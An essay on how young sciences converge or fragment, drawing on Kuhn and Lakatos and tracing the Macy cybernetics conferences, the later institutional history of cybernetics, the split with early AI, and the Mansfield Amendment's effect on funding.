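# Institutional Design and Convergence in Young Sciences: Cybernetics, Cognitive Science, Complexity Science and AI Alignment

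## Pre-paradigmatic sciences and the institutions that shape them

A pre-paradigmatic science is a field whose researchers do not yet share a paradigm and still argue over its foundations. A paradigm is a shared set of problems, methods and model solutions from which a field's researchers learn what counts as good work. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn introduced both ideas in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), drawing his main examples from physics and chemistry. Researchers in newer fields have since adopted these terms. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, for instance, applies them to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend.

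Cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cognitive science (the study of the mind) and complexity science (the study of systems with many interacting parts) all began in the twentieth century, with founders from several disciplines who hoped to find common ground. Some fields of this kind converge, as researchers increasingly agree on problems, methods and standards of good work, though not necessarily on a single theory. Others fragment into groups that no longer use each other's results, methods or standards. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference, since some fields may lack an easy first problem. Organization, which founders and funders can influence, may also play a part.

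### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

In Kuhn's account, no single view of light was generally accepted before Newton. One school thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it partly by an emanation from the eye. Each school treated the phenomena its own theory explained best as basic, and either explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. Because writers on optics could not assume a common body of belief, each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they argued with rival schools in their books as much as they dealt with nature. Kuhn regarded these writers as scientists, and Newton drew on their work, but Kuhn judged the net result to be "something less than science".

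More facts would not have settled the matter, because without a paradigm all facts seem about equally relevant. People collect whatever is easiest to find and overlook things that later turn out to be important. For example, almost none of the early catalogues of electrical effects mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it.

Electricity is also Kuhn's best example of how such a period ends. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as there were leading experimenters. Some started from attraction and friction, some gave repulsion equal standing, and others started from conduction and spoke of electricity as a fluid. Several of the fluid theorists tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win electricians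 over to his theory, though the theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians stopped arguing about first principles. They designed special equipment, ran more exacting experiments and wrote articles for one another instead of books for the learned public. The profession ignored those who held out. Franklin recalled that Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself almost the last of his sect.

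According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, rivalry between schools makes progress harder because arguing over fundamentals takes up energy that a school could have spent developing its own line of research. In Kuhn's sequence, a concrete achievement ends the rivalry, and the group usually forms specialist journals and societies and claims a place in the curriculum around the same time. Kuhn limited this pattern to the period before the trappings of specialization "acquired a prestige of their own". Since then, a group has had reason to found a journal before it has a paradigm, in the hope that one will follow.

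A common complaint about Kuhn, made even before his book was published, is that "paradigm" means too many things. In a letter of June 1961, quoted in Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, the former Harvard president James Conant warned that readers might dismiss Kuhn for using the word "as a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Margaret Masterman, an admirer of Kuhn who worked in the computer sciences, counted at least twenty-one senses in her chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). She sorted them into three groups: a world view, a set of scientific habits, and a concrete device, such as an instrument or an analogy, with which people solve puzzles. She thought the device came first, and that a new science starts with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to the field, before it has a theory.

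Kuhn accepted much of the criticism. In a 1969 postscript, he distinguished a community's whole set of commitments, which he renamed its "disciplinary matrix", from the solved problems that students learn to imitate, which he called "exemplars". He also conceded that the early schools have paradigms, but not the kind that picks out solvable puzzles and gives clues to their solutions.

That concession fits a distinction Masterman drew between two kinds of field. Some have no working technique, and their literature is hard to tell from philosophy. Others have too many techniques. Each one supports real puzzle-solving in its own area, but these areas are narrower than the subject and do not fit together. She put the psychology and social science of her day in the second group. People call both kinds pre-paradigmatic, but they need different things. Better coordination can do little for a field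 with no techniques to coordinate, while a field with several may need a deeper idea that absorbs them.

Karl Popper, writing in the same volume, doubted that science normally has one ruling theory per field. Rival theories of matter had existed since antiquity, with constant and fruitful discussion between them. Kuhn's postscript contains an answer to at least part of this objection. No single community specialized in the theory of matter until about 1920, and chemists in the early nineteenth century used the same combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. A field can therefore converge on tools and standards while leaving its deepest questions open. This answer does not address Popper's other point, that nothing is more fruitful than discussion between people with different frameworks, and that point is a reason not to treat convergence as good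 in itself.

### Lakatos's research programs

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) complained that Kuhn had left no way to tell scientific progress from intellectual decay. He proposed judging whole research programs instead of single theories. A program has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. It also has a problem-solving machinery that guides these adjustments. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and checks the assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or proposes an unseen planet and calculates where it should be.

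Since any program can protect itself in this way, Lakatos needed a test to separate progressive programs from degenerating ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes two conditions. A program is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts facts that neither its predecessor nor its rivals gave reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A program that fails either condition is degenerating. Lakatos's favorite example of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men had died. He cited Marxism as a failure because, he said, its followers explained each unexpected event only after it had happened.

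Critics of cognitive science have applied this test to the field as a whole, but Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, doubts that this is wise. One reason for caution is that Lakatos himself asked for leniency toward young programs, which "may take decades before they get off the ground", and allowed that a degenerating program can recover, so a verdict on a young field is always provisional. Another is that the test applies to programs, and a field may contain several. A field with three programs that each predict new facts from a different hard core has not converged, even though none of the programs is degenerating.

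Lakatos observed that scientists tend to join progressive research programs, but they can do so only where there are posts and training for them. A durable program therefore has to produce new researchers as well as results.

### Survival, institutionalization and spread

People often conflate three outcomes when they ask whether a new science succeeded. An organization may survive, with its building, donors and staff. A field may become institutionalized, gaining the jobs, training, journals and societies that let it outlive its founders. Or its ideas may spread into other fields, with or without the original name.

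Any of these can happen without the others. Kuhn mentions astrology, which lasted for centuries in growing isolation from professional science. The theory of matter, by contrast, was long used as a tool by many groups of specialists, none of whom treated it as their own field. In *Complexity sciences*, Li Vigni considers a discipline to be something that reproduces its own activity from one generation to the next, and so does not call complexity science a discipline, even though its institutes and vocabulary have spread widely.

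Convergence is distinct from institutional growth. A few dozen people who exchange drafts and meet at the same conferences can agree closely on what good work is before their field has any departments. Kuhn thought that scientific communities of this kind typically had about a hundred members. A field with many departments may still contain people who agree on very little.

This last possibility is a particular risk for fields that draw on several disciplines. Work is multidisciplinary when the disciplines study one subject side by side, each with its own methods, and interdisciplinary when they exchange and combine methods and concepts. If a linguist and a psychologist both study how people understand sentences, and each publishes for colleagues in their own discipline, their work is multidisciplinary. It becomes interdisciplinary when the psychologist uses the linguist's grammar to choose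 which sentences to test, and the linguist revises the grammar in response to the reaction times. A shared building or society is evidence only of multidisciplinary work. Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin'*, call the distinction between the two kinds of work fundamental to their dispute with other researchers over the state of cognitive science.

### Five features of organization

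New sciences differ in who funds them and for how long, what their rules of membership are, whether they share problems, whether they share a formalism or model system, and how they reproduce themselves through training, jobs and journals. Each of these factors can help a field converge or harm it. Machine learning, which moved to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in the 2010s, provides recent examples of both.

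Long-term funding gives a young program the decades that Lakatos thought it might need. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports that senior researchers in language technology recalled "patient money" from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which at first asked for no deliverables. This arrangement put little pressure on researchers to compare results, and people judged a system by how much its demonstration astonished them. A single large funder can also impose order. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA later had the authority and the money to make common tasks the norm across AI research. But a field that depends on one funder is in trouble if the funder leaves or has the wrong idea of progress.

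Strict membership keeps a group small enough for its members to talk to each other. The same veterans remembered conferences where "everybody knew each other", and people who argue face to face for years can work out common standards without writing them down. But a group that picks its members may agree only because it never invited those who would have objected. Open membership brings in new methods and critics, but also newcomers who do not know the same literature and may reopen questions that the founders thought closed. Kuhn saw some use in differences of judgment within a community because they spread risk. If everyone embraced each new theory, science would cease, and if nobody did, there would be few or no revolutions.

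Shared problems make results comparable, even between people who distrust each other's theories. In machine learning, these problems are usually benchmarks, which combine a prediction task, a fixed dataset, a score and a public ranking. Some of the language researchers recalled that benchmarks took over coordinating the field once it had grown too large to rely on people knowing each other. Benchmarks can also change minds. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson credits the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet with overcoming a stigma against neural networks, because skeptics already understood the test.

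Benchmarks do damage when researchers pursue a high score instead of the question it was meant to help answer. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays an argument by Koch and Peterson that researchers who need a record score to publish will play safe by refining proven methods. They partly blame narrow benchmarks for the rapid decline of other approaches, such as Bayesian networks, after about 2014. The rankings can also be unreliable. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test set, and that chance variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. Masterman called the general danger premature "normal science", in which followers of a fashion imitate one another before anyone has checked that the technique suits the subject.

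A formalism is a mathematical or computational language in which researchers state their field's problems and results. Kuhn thought that the power of a science generally grows with the number of formulas its members accept without dispute, because they can apply mathematics to each one. But people can use the same equation and mean different things by it. Physics students learn how *f = ma* applies to the world by working through problems about pendulums and inclined planes. A new field that imports its mathematics from elsewhere may have no such exercises, and its members may also neglect whatever the mathematics cannot express.

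A model system is one simple object that everyone in a community agrees to study. It gives the community more concrete common ground, because laboratories can check their results against each other's. But researchers risk mistaking a quirk of the object for a general law.

Training, jobs and journals keep a field going after its founders are gone. Students who learn from the same examples seldom disagree later about fundamentals, which preserves a field's mistakes as well as its agreement. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) traces the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a neural network with a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, which its makers presented at a machine learning conference in December 2012. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a dedicated conference the next year. This fits Kuhn's sequence, in which achievement comes before institutions, and it suggests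 that journals and conferences may be common in converged fields because convergence produced them. When they come before any agreement, they can just as well help rival schools persist.

### Measures of convergence

Citation patterns are the easiest evidence to collect. If members of different disciplines cite the same works and each other, the field is probably more than a shared name. Schunn, however, finds problems with hierarchical cluster analysis, a common way of grouping journals by their citations. The method places each journal on a single branch of a tree, even if the journal belongs equally to two disciplines. Citations are also better evidence that researchers read each other's work than that they agree. Most early researchers on electricity read one another's works, but their theories had only a family resemblance.

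A common curriculum is better evidence of agreement, since a department has to decide what every student must know. Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, treat the lack of one as evidence against agreement in cognitive science. But Schunn suggests that differences between departments may be a sensible adaptation in an interdisciplinary field, in which case uniform training is the wrong test.

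The most direct measure is whether experts, judging separately, agree on which work is good. But scientists can share values and still apply them differently, even in a mature science. Einstein found the inconsistencies of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary research to resolve them, though the physics of their time was not pre-paradigmatic. Low agreement can mean either that a field has no common standards or that its experts are judging a hard case.

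## The Macy conferences on cybernetics, 1946–1953

Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, paid for ten small conferences on how machines, animals and societies regulate themselves. The members included mathematicians, engineers, brain researchers, psychologists and anthropologists. One of them, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, gave the subject its name in the book *Cybernetics* (1948). The theory of feedback and a model of the nerve cell as a logical device seemed general enough to give the members a common language.

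### Feedback and the logical neuron

Feedback occurs when the result of an action returns as a signal and changes the next action. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting on its dial, then raises the heat if the room is too cold and lowers it if the room is too warm. This is negative feedback, because the correction opposes the change that set it off.

The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, who chaired all ten conferences, and the mathematician Walter Pitts worked on both formalisms. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, they write that every feedback loop has a closed path, a time the signal needs to travel around it, and a gain, which is the size of the returning disturbance relative to the original one.

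Suppose a draft briefly cools a room from 20 degrees to 18, and the extra heat arrives only after the draft has passed. If the gain is one half, the two-degree drop causes a one-degree rise, so the room goes to 21 degrees, then 19.5, then 20.25, and settles at 20. With a gain of exactly one, it swings between 22 and 18 indefinitely. With a gain of one and a half, it goes to 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, and the swings grow until something limits them or breaks. Gain also depends on how fast the disturbance changes, so a loop that steadies slow changes may amplify quick ones.

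The current in a thermostat's wire is tiny compared with the heat of the furnace it controls. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that the information going around a loop matters and the energy does not. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow had used the theory of such loops to explain purpose. They described a goal as the state to which a loop keeps returning, so they could explain purposeful behavior using only the present and the immediate past. The same description fitted the governor of a steam engine, a self-steering torpedo and an animal approaching food.

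McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the nerve cell in the same year. At any moment a nerve cell either fires or does not, so its firing can stand for a statement that is true or false. If a cell C fires only when it receives signals from cells A and B at once, it computes "A and B". If one signal is enough, C computes "A or B". If a signal from B blocks C, then C computes "A and not B". An animal could use the last arrangement to approach food (A) unless it senses danger (B).

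C cannot fire when neither A nor B does. That leaves three cases (A alone, B alone, or both), and since C may or may not fire in each, there are eight possible rules. If another cell supplies a constant background signal, C can also fire when neither A nor B does. That makes sixteen rules, one for each logical function of two statements. McCulloch and Pitts argued that a network with enough of these cells and a memory could compute any computable number. A closed loop of cells could supply the memory, because a signal would keep circulating in it after the stimulus had gone.

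That loop linked the two formalisms, but feedback theory mostly dealt with quantities that vary smoothly, while the logical neuron was either on or off.

### A medical foundation and its conference method

Kate Macy Ladd created the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation in 1930 with a gift of $5 million. In her letter of gift, quoted in *The History of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation* (Tudico, 2012), she said she wanted the trustees to concentrate on a few problems and suggested that they favor work that integrated the medical sciences, which she thought had become too specialized. She also expected the foundation to care more about "the architecture of ideas" than about buildings and laboratories. A program of conferences suited these wishes.

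Lawrence Frank, a former senior executive of the foundation, and Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of its medical office, steered it toward cybernetics. Both had followed research on homeostasis, the body's ability to hold conditions such as its temperature steady. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* traces the series to a meeting on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes that Fremont-Smith arranged in May 1942. Rosenblueth departed from both topics to present the ideas about feedback and purpose, and his talk excited everyone. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later said she had been too absorbed to notice that she had broken a tooth. When the war ended, McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson pressed for a follow-up meeting. Fremont-Smith had planned to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, but he took Bateson's advice and added social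 scientists.

About twenty core members attended regularly, with some turnover, and more than forty guests also came, most of them only once. The conferences usually lasted two days. Conversation and debate took up more of the time than papers, with Fremont-Smith occasionally refereeing. He told the first meeting that each group was "an experiment" and that there would be more meetings if the members were excited enough to want them. He opened each conference by reminding participants that the new ideas needed a new language.

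The format did not include joint research, though some members did related work between meetings. McCulloch, in *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, recalled that many members had tried observations and experiments inspired by feedback but could rarely collect enough data in the six months available. So after the fifth conference, the group met once a year instead of twice. Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener did produce a quantitative analysis of clonus, a series of muscle contractions that begins when the loop behind a stretch reflex has too much gain. Their analysis was close to an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, but an anthropologist or a psychiatrist could not easily practice on a problem in physiology.

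Outsiders had little chance to learn from the early meetings. Attempts to record them mostly failed, Mead took notes in a shorthand nobody else could read, and the foundation published no proceedings for the first five. Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer to the group, edited the transactions from the sixth meeting on, with help from Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber.

### What the members argued about

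The group used three titles for its conferences before adopting one that included the word "cybernetics". According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, the first conference, in March 1946, was on "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". The next two were about "teleological", or goal-directed, mechanisms, and the fourth had another new title. At the sixth, in 1949, von Foerster suggested replacing the unwieldy title with Wiener's new word, which headed the program from 1950. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, points out that von Foerster suggested this because his English was limited, and sees little evidence that the members were consciously trying to found a field.

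Participants disagreed through almost the whole series about whether the brain is analog or digital. An analog device represents a number by a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a voltage, while a digital device uses separate stable states. At the first meeting, the physiologist Ralph Gerard remarked that the brain works much more like an analog device than a digital one, which cast doubt on the digital McCulloch–Pitts neuron. The mathematicians tended to favor digital models and the psychologists analog ones.

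Members hoped that Wolfgang Köhler, a leading Gestalt psychologist who explained perception by continuous fields in the brain, could help with the related problem of how the brain perceives a form as a whole. At the second meeting they had failed to agree on a definition of either "field" or "Gestalt" and postponed the matter until he could attend. Bateson privately warned McCulloch that this might draw the group into a quarrel within one discipline. Köhler spoke at the fourth meeting, in October 1947. Pitts and McCulloch told him that his theory had no empirical basis, and a long argument followed over continuous and digital models. The psychologist Molly Harrower was so disappointed by his reception that she threatened to resign, and by the sixth meeting she had resigned.

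In 1950 Gerard essentially repeated his objection from four years earlier, and Bateson asked for a clear distinction between the two terms. Heinrich Klüver, the psychologist who had first asked the group how the brain perceives form, complained that Köhler's fields and McCulloch's digital models were both too abstract to explain what the visual system does.

Other arguments ended quickly. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued in a message that the brain had too few neurons to account for human abilities, so there had to be other mechanisms, perhaps in the biochemistry of the cell. The physiologists were pleased, and McCulloch defended the model. Pitts then ended the debate by showing that von Neumann's calculation was invalid. The group never found a comparable test for whether the brain was digital.

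McCulloch nevertheless included a digital answer in his 1953 summary of what the members agreed on, writing that nerve cells would normally have to act discretely to handle the amount of information that passes through them. He was a party to the dispute, and he admitted that readers might find the consensus more often in his statement than in the transactions. At the same meeting he reported strong arguments against his and Pitts's theory of how networks of neurons recognize shapes and musical chords.

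Psychoanalysis also caused repeated conflict. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie had proposed that the core of every neurosis was a process repeating itself in a closed loop, but putting his subject in the group's own terms did little to win over his critics. Pitts found no coherent theory in psychoanalysis, and Bateson, himself a social scientist, thought it lacked objectivity. Rosenblueth argued that a mental event either happens or does not, so calling one unconscious made no sense. By 1952 Kubie was playing down the theory and presenting himself as a naturalist who observed emotions. The critics may have had good reasons, but the American Society for Cybernetics thinks their suspicion of mental terms also discouraged discussion of learning and of the observer's role in science, two topics that later became important to cybernetics.

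### Who was missing

Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, yet no economist or political scientist attended any of the ten conferences. A few members nevertheless used feedback to explain market fluctuations and arms races. Wiener doubted that his statistical method for detecting causes in a feedback loop would work on social problems, because it needed long records of events and the available records were too short.

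In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage presented his theory of decisions, which assumed that a person's options can be ranked on a single scale of utility. McCulloch objected that choices are usually not so simple. He and Pitts had already argued this from experiments in which hungry rats preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food, a circle that no single scale can produce. This was a direct challenge to a basic assumption of economics, but no economist was present to answer it.

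Whitaker finds that most participants came from neurology or psychology, and that core members tended to invite people they knew or who shared their views, so the same camps persisted throughout. Outsiders often did not fit in. Members blocked a proposal to admit the child psychiatrist Erik Erikson, whose talk they had found not rigorous enough. The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had wanted in the core group, came to the fifth meeting and did not return.

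The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *The Mechanization of the Mind*, counted what the group discussed. His unit was roughly one presentation together with the debate it provoked. The American Society for Cybernetics gives his totals as follows:

| Topic | Units of discussion |
|---|---|
| Logical machines as a model of both brain and computer | 17 |
| Human and social communication | 11 |
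| Analogies between organisms and machines | 7 |
| Neuroses and the pathology of mental life | 7 |
| Robots and other "cybernetics machines" | 5 at most |
| Information theory | 4 |
| Abnormal communication | 2 |
| General epistemology | 1 |

Dupuy associates the largest topic, almost a third of the total, with McCulloch's interests. The topics of organisms and machines and of information theory were closer to Wiener's interests and together make up 11 units. Six of the 11 units on communication were about language. Feedback in social systems has no heading of its own, although most of the conference titles mentioned it. Dupuy says the categories are his own, and the surviving evidence for the first five meetings is mostly notes, letters and McCulloch's summary reports.

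Wiener and von Neumann, the two most famous members, did not attend the eighth meeting, in 1951, or any later one. At the ninth meeting, McCulloch said that schedule conflicts were keeping regulars away and that secrecy prevented some, including von Neumann, from discussing their work. At the last meeting, he said that Wiener was happily immersed in relativity, although Umpleby (2008), in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*, mentions a break between Wiener and McCulloch. The organizers supposedly moved that meeting to Princeton for von Neumann's convenience.

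By then the group was tired. Teuber thought the final discussion so empty that he threatened to resign as an editor if anyone published it, and the transactions, which appeared in 1955, contain only the papers. In his summary, McCulloch admitted how little the members had settled. Their "most notable agreement", he wrote, was that they had learned to know one another better and to "fight fair in our shirt sleeves". At one point they had become so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to drop the subject for the rest of the conference.

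### Failure or success?

Several historians and participants think that the conferences failed to create a science. Whitaker observes that people who arrived as mathematicians and psychologists left as the same, and none claimed to have become a cybernetician. Umpleby, himself a cybernetician, suggests that the movement may never have come together, and Mead said in 1968 that it had fragmented. Dupuy judges the group by the most ambitious standard, a science of mental behavior that would resolve the philosophical problem of mind and matter, and his final chapter is called "Aspects of a Failure".

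The transcripts probably make the group look more divided than it was. McCulloch gave the floor to whoever disagreed, because he found that this kept everyone alert, and he noted that members who understood and agreed went unrecorded in the transactions. There are no transcripts of the first five meetings, which were by all accounts the liveliest. But McCulloch, who knew better than any later reader what the silent members thought, did not claim a unified theory.

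Hayles (2016), in *Boundary Disputes*, gives a more favorable account. She writes that the discipline "solidified around key concepts" at the conferences and then spread through American intellectual life through members, guests and sympathizers. The evidence that it spread this way is stronger than the evidence that it solidified at the conferences. Whitaker argues that feedback, circular causality and goal-directed mechanisms were all in place by 1942, and that the conferences added little except the name and some information theory. On information theory, McCulloch ended his summary by hoping that the members would soon agree to use the phrase "quantity of information" very sparingly.

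The conferences' ideas did spread between disciplines. In September 1946 Bateson ran a separate meeting for social scientists, where Wiener and von Neumann told the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton about feedback. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist who studied small groups, joined as a follower of Gestalt psychology and by 1951 was using more exact concepts that resembled those of information theory. *The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics* credits the meetings with helping to make the mind a topic of objective research again. Although the group's leading members were hostile to mental terms, they had shown how purpose and memory could have mechanisms.

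Historians who look only for joint results can miss this kind of influence. In *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims (1991) first tried to assess what individual members had contributed to their disciplines, but he could not form a coherent account from the material. He managed to do so when he instead studied their conversations and the role of elite groups whose shared assumptions decide what a field funds and publishes. Heims concentrated on the social scientists, so his book is a better guide to what they took from the meetings than to what the engineers and mathematicians took.

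The series partly achieved what its patron wanted. Ladd had asked for the integration of knowledge, and Fremont-Smith told the sixth meeting that communication across the sciences was perhaps the most urgent need of the era. The conferences got people from distant fields to talk to each other for seven years. But Fremont-Smith also hoped this would lead to a unification of physics and psychology, and he had given the members no common problem that might have brought them closer to it.

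It is also hard to say how much of the spread the conferences caused. Whitaker thinks Frank, Mead and Bateson were so enthusiastic after the 1942 meeting, and so well connected, that they might have carried the same ideas into the social sciences without further meetings, though more slowly.

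## Cybernetics after the conferences: laboratories, societies and state funding

When the Macy conferences ended in 1953, cybernetics had a name, a few shared ideas and some famous advocates, but no departments, professional society or steady source of money. Over the next few decades, laboratories, societies and governments put the same ideas to very different uses. Umpleby divides the results into roughly four research traditions:

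| Tradition | Founding figures | Main professional societies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and robotics | Alan Turing, John von Neumann | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Control engineering | Norbert Wiener | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, including its Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society |
| Second-order cybernetics | Warren McCulloch | American Society for Cybernetics |
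| Social cybernetics | Gregory Bateson, Margaret Mead | American Society for Cybernetics; a group within the International Sociological Association |

The first two traditions joined large professions, while the other two had to share one small society. Control engineers worked on systems ranging from thermostats to automated assembly lines, and they could teach feedback through set problems, much as physicists teach mechanics. Their students found work as engineers whether or not they used the word "cybernetics".

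Umpleby writes as a participant. He earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois, where he belonged to the leading American group in the field, and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. His history concentrates on the last two traditions, and his choice of founders is debatable. For example, McCulloch's on-off model of the nerve cell fits the first tradition at least as well as the third.

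### The Dartmouth workshop and artificial intelligence

In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the mathematician John McCarthy $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy wanted to investigate whether people could program machines to imitate features of human intelligence. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, he coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal. The participants did not build an intelligent machine that summer, but leading scientists took up McCarthy's term and his main ideas.

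Umpleby treats the 1956 workshop as the point where two groups parted. Researchers who studied the brain valued work that explained cognition, while engineers valued work that led to useful machines. Afterwards, cyberneticians and AI researchers had little to do with each other. The Macy group had already argued for years over whether the brain was digital, so the workshop may have confirmed an existing split more than it caused one.

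The AI researchers took up a narrower problem. A program that plays checkers either wins or loses, and its author can improve it without first settling how the brain works or how societies regulate themselves. Their support was also concentrated. Technology's Stories traces the first AI boom to military research centers and three universities: MIT, Carnegie Mellon and, somewhat later, Stanford. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* notes that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, were AI specialists. These four founded the three leading AI laboratories and helped build the computer science programs around them. Their students could therefore earn degrees in a discipline that was hiring, and the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s despite its failures.

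### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy transactions, tried to establish a permanent institution for cybernetics. He was a physicist from Vienna who submitted a dissertation in 1944 but never received his doctorate, because he could not produce the "Proof of Aryan Descent" that the Nazi state required. The University of Illinois nevertheless made him a professor of electrical engineering. After a sabbatical studying physiology with McCulloch and Arturo Rosenblueth, he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at Illinois on January 1, 1958. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”* names the BCL and MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics as the two main American centers of cybernetics.

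The laboratory's researchers studied how organisms process information and tried to build machines on the same principles. One device, the Numarete, counted the objects placed in front of it. It combined light sensors with a network of McCulloch–Pitts cells that all worked at once, whereas an ordinary computer carried out one instruction at a time. Other projects dealt with white blood cells, world population growth, and self-organization, the emergence of order in a system without an outside designer. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby moved from England to join the laboratory in 1961, and the philosopher Gotthard Günther arrived the same year to work on new systems of logic.

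Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* lists 25 grants and contracts between 1958 and 1974. The armed services supplied 17, 15 of them from the Air Force. The university paid only a fraction of the costs, and even the secretary's wages came out of research money. This gave von Foerster great freedom, but it meant his department had little invested in the laboratory's survival.

In its first decade the BCL paid students to work on research projects but did almost no teaching and had no course of study. Some students earned degrees at Illinois while working at the BCL, including Umpleby and the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. From the late 1960s the staff taught more, in ways that annoyed the administration. Students in a course on heuristics produced a *Whole University Catalogue* that discussed drug use and, according to its critics, contained obscenities. Parents protested, and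 von Foerster had to justify himself at a hearing.

More than a hundred authors published through the laboratory, on subjects from biochemistry to dance, and the range widened over time. But the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a frequent visitor, could not remember anything like a general meeting. He recalled that von Foerster talked to every group and understood them all, but that the groups did not all understand one another. Müller finds the same pattern in the groups' citations. Much of the BCL was therefore multidisciplinary, and von Foerster made most of the connections between its parts. No successor was available when he retired, and the laboratory closed in the mid-1970s. Müller cites a report that ten years later nobody at the university remembered it.

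### The Mansfield Amendment

Umpleby attributes the laboratory's loss of funding to the Mansfield Amendment, which he describes as an attempt to reduce campus unrest over the Vietnam War by cutting off government money for research unrelated to a military mission. The amendment, section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), was narrower than he describes. It took effect on November 19, 1969, and barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It did not apply to civilian agencies, and it covered only the money that Congress had authorized for the fiscal year ending in June 1970.

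Congress soon relaxed the test. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, dated October 7, 1970, required only that the Secretary of Defense see a "potential relationship" between a project and some military function. In the next section, Congress called for more government support of basic science and for a larger share of that support to come through the National Science Foundation.

The direct effect of the first version was small. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, had complained that the Defense Department was spending $400 million a year on research without a military mission. Physics Today reported that officials replied that much of it did relate to military needs. At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, checked how the department had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization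 Act* shows that the services reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million that year, about 2 percent of the research budget. Many would probably have received more money in later years, and the count leaves out new proposals that officials may have rejected because of the law.

A project's fate depended heavily on who reviewed it, because the department had issued no common guidance. The Navy rejected five of 200 physics projects in a first review and 47 in the final review. It also dropped a fourteen-year study of tooth decay on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later called DARPA, read the law more broadly and disqualified no projects. ARPA was the chief sponsor of the big AI laboratories, so the law threatened AI much less than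 it threatened research that depended on the Air Force.

The dates of the BCL's grants also suggest that the amendment was not the main cause. According to Müller's list, five military grants were running at the start of 1969. All five had expired by the end of September, and only two new ones began in October, seven weeks before the law took effect. One of the two expired in 1970 without a replacement. The Air Force replaced the other with a grant that ran until September 1972, almost three years after Congress had supposedly cut the laboratory off. The list omits the amounts, but the number of military grants was clearly falling before the amendment passed.

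Müller's later article *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* gives more weight to the closing of the Air Force's Directorate of Information Sciences. Two of its officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, had supported the BCL and similar groups. They had promised Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher at the University of Georgia, a larger contract to follow the one that expired in December 1969. In January he received a telegram saying there was no money. Glasersfeld believed that the Air Force had forced the two officials out mainly because they were civilians. The amendment may have played some part, since the office closed around the time it took effect, but the BCL might have lost these patrons anyway.

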